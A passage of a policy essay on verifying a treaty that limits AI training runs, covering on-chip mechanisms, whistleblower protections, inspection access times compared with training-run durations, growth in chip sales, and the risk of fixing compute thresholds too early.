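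Rerunning shows that a declared job was real, but it can't reveal a job that the operator never declared. To find undeclared jobs, inspectors must add up all the time the chips could have been working and check whether the declared jobs account for it. Rerunning also requires computers that neither government can tamper with or use to steal the other's models, which Scher and Thiergart say is difficult. Building such computers takes time, so a clause that makes rerunning compulsory from the first day would be hard to honour. A duty to keep the records and hand over fingerprints could start sooner, and inspectors could rerun the work once the computers were ready.

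### Mechanisms on the chip

In principle, a chip could count its own operations, sign a record of its work or stop when a licence expired. These functions could give inspectors the most precise evidence without stationing them beside every rack. One design described by Ansari would put 10,000 small security circuits on each chip and use less than 1 per cent of its area. The H100 already has performance counters and ways to prove its identity, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

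Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in under two years. It would enclose a secure processor alongside the AI chip and destroy the chip if someone opened the case. That could shorten the wait, although inspectors would still have to fit the device to millions of chips.

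Security is the hardest part because the party suspected of cheating owns the chips. Ansari argues that a government with a specialist laboratory could break into individual chips but would struggle to break into thousands. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more serious, since it could affect every chip in a production run. Ansari proposes that tampering should leave evidence, as with the IAEA's seals, rather than be impossible. That standard is sensible only if inspectors have a right to take chips away and open them.

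A remote off-switch also raises a political objection, because countries that import chips will hesitate to let foreign governments disable them, even if several governments must agree before any shutdown. Negotiators could accept devices that report on a chip but refuse ones that control it.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal a violation that no sensor covers, including a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower schemes are simple enough to start now. How well these schemes work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Fewer people need to know about a hidden run as AI systems take over more of the work.

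Interviews let inspectors compare accounts and notice contradictions, though practised liars may go undetected. The legal details matter more here than the technology. Chemical weapons inspectors can interview staff only with government representatives present, and the same rule in an AI treaty would discourage an engineer from reporting a secret government project. A treaty could instead promise private interviews, protected channels for reports, and safe residence abroad for whistleblowers and their families. Governments might resist these terms, but none of them requires new technology.

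### Testing before a treaty

Much of the technical work is at an early stage. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on verification technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a halt agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed shut until better tools let them reopen. This fits the three readiness studies, and it means that a halt could still be checked with immature tools but would be more expensive.

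Baker and colleagues want pilot schemes and "red teaming", in which specialists try to defeat a method. Laboratory trials like Kimpson's can't establish whether officials from rival countries would accept the same reading as evidence. In the newsletter *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear weapons analyst Panda (2026) draws on nuclear verification to urge technical work even while a political agreement seems unlikely. Panda also proposes an expert exchange on verification. Chinese and Western researchers have already written a paper together, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Governments could go further and rehearse inspections at their own data centres, as several did at chemical plants before 1993.

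### A 70-hour run and a 108-hour wait

How quickly inspectors need to get in depends partly on how quickly someone could complete a prohibited training run. The MIRI draft bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, but chips in a large run spend some of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of that rate is a more realistic assumption. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would perform nearly 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and reach the limit in about 70 hours. The draft's timetable gives 28 hours, the time the same chips would take at full speed.

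| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40 per cent of full speed |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 6,500 | 108 hours |
| 10,000 | 70 hours |
| 29,000 | 24 hours |
| 700,000 | 1 hour |

The last row corresponds roughly to the size of New Carlisle, a data centre that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

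Under the chemical convention, inspectors can wait up to 108 hours after landing before they enter an undeclared site. If 10,000 chips started a run as the inspectors landed, the run would finish 38 hours before the end of that wait. Under the draft's 24-hour rule, inspectors would enter when the run was about a third complete, but a cluster of more than 29,000 chips could still finish it before they entered.

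Fast access would be less decisive than these comparisons suggest. A government planning to cheat would start before anyone requested an inspection, and its rivals might suspect nothing until the run was over. A run 100 times larger than the limit would occupy the 10,000 chips for about 290 days, so a five-day delay in access would rarely matter. A short deadline is therefore most useful for stopping runs near the limit and for saving evidence that the operator could destroy.

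A 70-hour training run at a secret 10-megawatt site would use about 700 megawatt-hours of electricity, and a power company might have a record of it. The building, chips and cooling equipment would still be there afterwards. This evidence would show that the site could have done the training, but the same chips could have used that much power answering questions. A computation leaves nothing on a chip comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors found at undeclared places in Iran. The best evidence would be the finished model, the training data, the logs and the people who did the work.

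The operator could delete the logs within hours and send the model elsewhere or copy it to a portable drive. Chemical inspectors may not search people who leave a site on foot. That exemption makes sense for artillery shells but would be a serious gap for an AI model. *Article X* of the web version of the MIRI draft closes that gap, but a copy could still leave over the internet. Inspectors would need a right to secure the computers and network connections immediately, rather than managed access rules that let the owner shut everything down.

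More evidence would survive at a declared site if inspectors already held meter readings and fingerprints of the work. They would have to account for chip use very accurately, though, because an error that hardly matters to a company's electricity bill could conceal a prohibited run. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which is only 0.8 per cent of the hours available from 10,000 chips in a year, and about one part in 9,000 of those available at a site the size of New Carlisle.

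### Adapting nuclear and chemical practice

Continuous monitoring would avoid some of these problems because inspectors would not have to arrive before the evidence disappeared. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and finds that international agencies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. It proposes a new agency, modelled on the OPCW, that would constantly monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and carry out inspections when something looked wrong.

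The most useful proposed change to OPCW practice is an automatic trigger, meaning that an unusual reading would start an inspection without any government having to accuse another. This could help with rights such as the challenge inspection for chemical weapons, which no state has ever requested. However, the trigger would work only where governments supplied honest data, and a secret site might not appear in the data. False alarms could also use up the 20 challenge inspections a year that the MIRI draft allows in each state. Negotiators can agree that an agency may inspect on its own initiative, but they can't sensibly choose which reading should trigger an inspection until someone has measured the error rate at full scale.

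An AI inspection agency would be harder to staff than the IAEA or the OPCW. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 for inspectors at those two agencies with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. A treaty right to examine training code is of little use if the agency can't hire people who understand the code.

Some preparation needs neither a treaty nor an agency. Krawec compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and thought a database of public information was among the most feasible. The IAEA uses software to collect news, research papers, company announcements and other public material, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could do the same for data centres, chip shipments and new models. This would not give them access to any site, but it would later help inspectors decide where to go.

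### What six years would mean

Iraq admitted to its secret enrichment programme in July 1991, and the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997. Nuclear technology changed little in those six years, so the protocol still addressed the failure that had prompted it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that chemical weapons inspection rules from the 1990s also remain largely suitable. They estimate that AI changes in cycles of six to 24 months, so six years would span three to 12 cycles.

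The supply of hardware is growing quickly too. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. If that continued for six years, one quarter's sales would provide about 244 (2.5<sup>6</sup>) times as much computing power as a quarter's sales today, equal to about 61 years of sales at today's rate.

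That is an illustration, not a forecast. Growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Shortages of electricity or money could slow it further. But even growth of 1.5-fold a year would multiply sales by 11 in six years. A halt that also controlled chip production would change the calculation, so the figures mainly show the effect of agreeing on inspections slowly while chip sales continue.

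States also took years to adopt the Additional Protocol after its approval. If an AI treaty were adopted as slowly, inspectors could have rules written for thousands of data centres but face a far larger number of unregistered sites and chips by the time those rules took effect. Engineers would have time to improve their sensors during the delay, but inspectors would have more hardware to find.

### The risk of fixing the wrong terms

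The same speed is a good reason not to put too much detail in a treaty early. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold each year, the rate cited in the MIRI draft, it would fall by a factor of 729 in six years. A model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would then need about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and 16 H100s could train it in two and a half days, compared with five years today. Both the training limit and the cluster size above which owners must register would be far too high.

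Negotiators could also set the wrong limit at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten found absolute limits on training compute in four proposals for international agreements. One set the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, another at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousandfold range. Limits on training compute can also miss improvements that come from using more computation when a model answers, or from teaching a small model to imitate a larger one.

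Chip names go out of date as well. Nvidia has begun shipping its Rubin chips, two generations after the H100. Google's TPU, its main alternative to Nvidia chips, is also spreading. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. A treaty that listed only Nvidia models would have missed them all. The MIRI draft avoids this mistake by using the H100 as a unit of computing power, but its drafters would still have to decide whether ordinary gaming chips count.

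*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limits. It cites the European Union's AI law, which lets the European Commission update the law's computing threshold without new legislation. The chemical convention's simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals is a treaty precedent. Revisions would have to take effect quickly, without ratification by every parliament, because the limits lose two-thirds of their force each year.

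The objection is much weaker against rights of access. A right to enter any suspected site, secure its computers, take samples of its chips and interview its staff in private doesn't depend on which company made the chips. It could still fail if negotiators defined a "site" as a large data centre and developers learned to train across hundreds of small ones. Detailed procedures could also give violators a legal defence. If a treaty made a particular power test sufficient proof of compliance, an operator who learned to fool the test could break the ban and still be judged compliant. Inspectors would therefore need the right to use other methods even when a declared site had passed.
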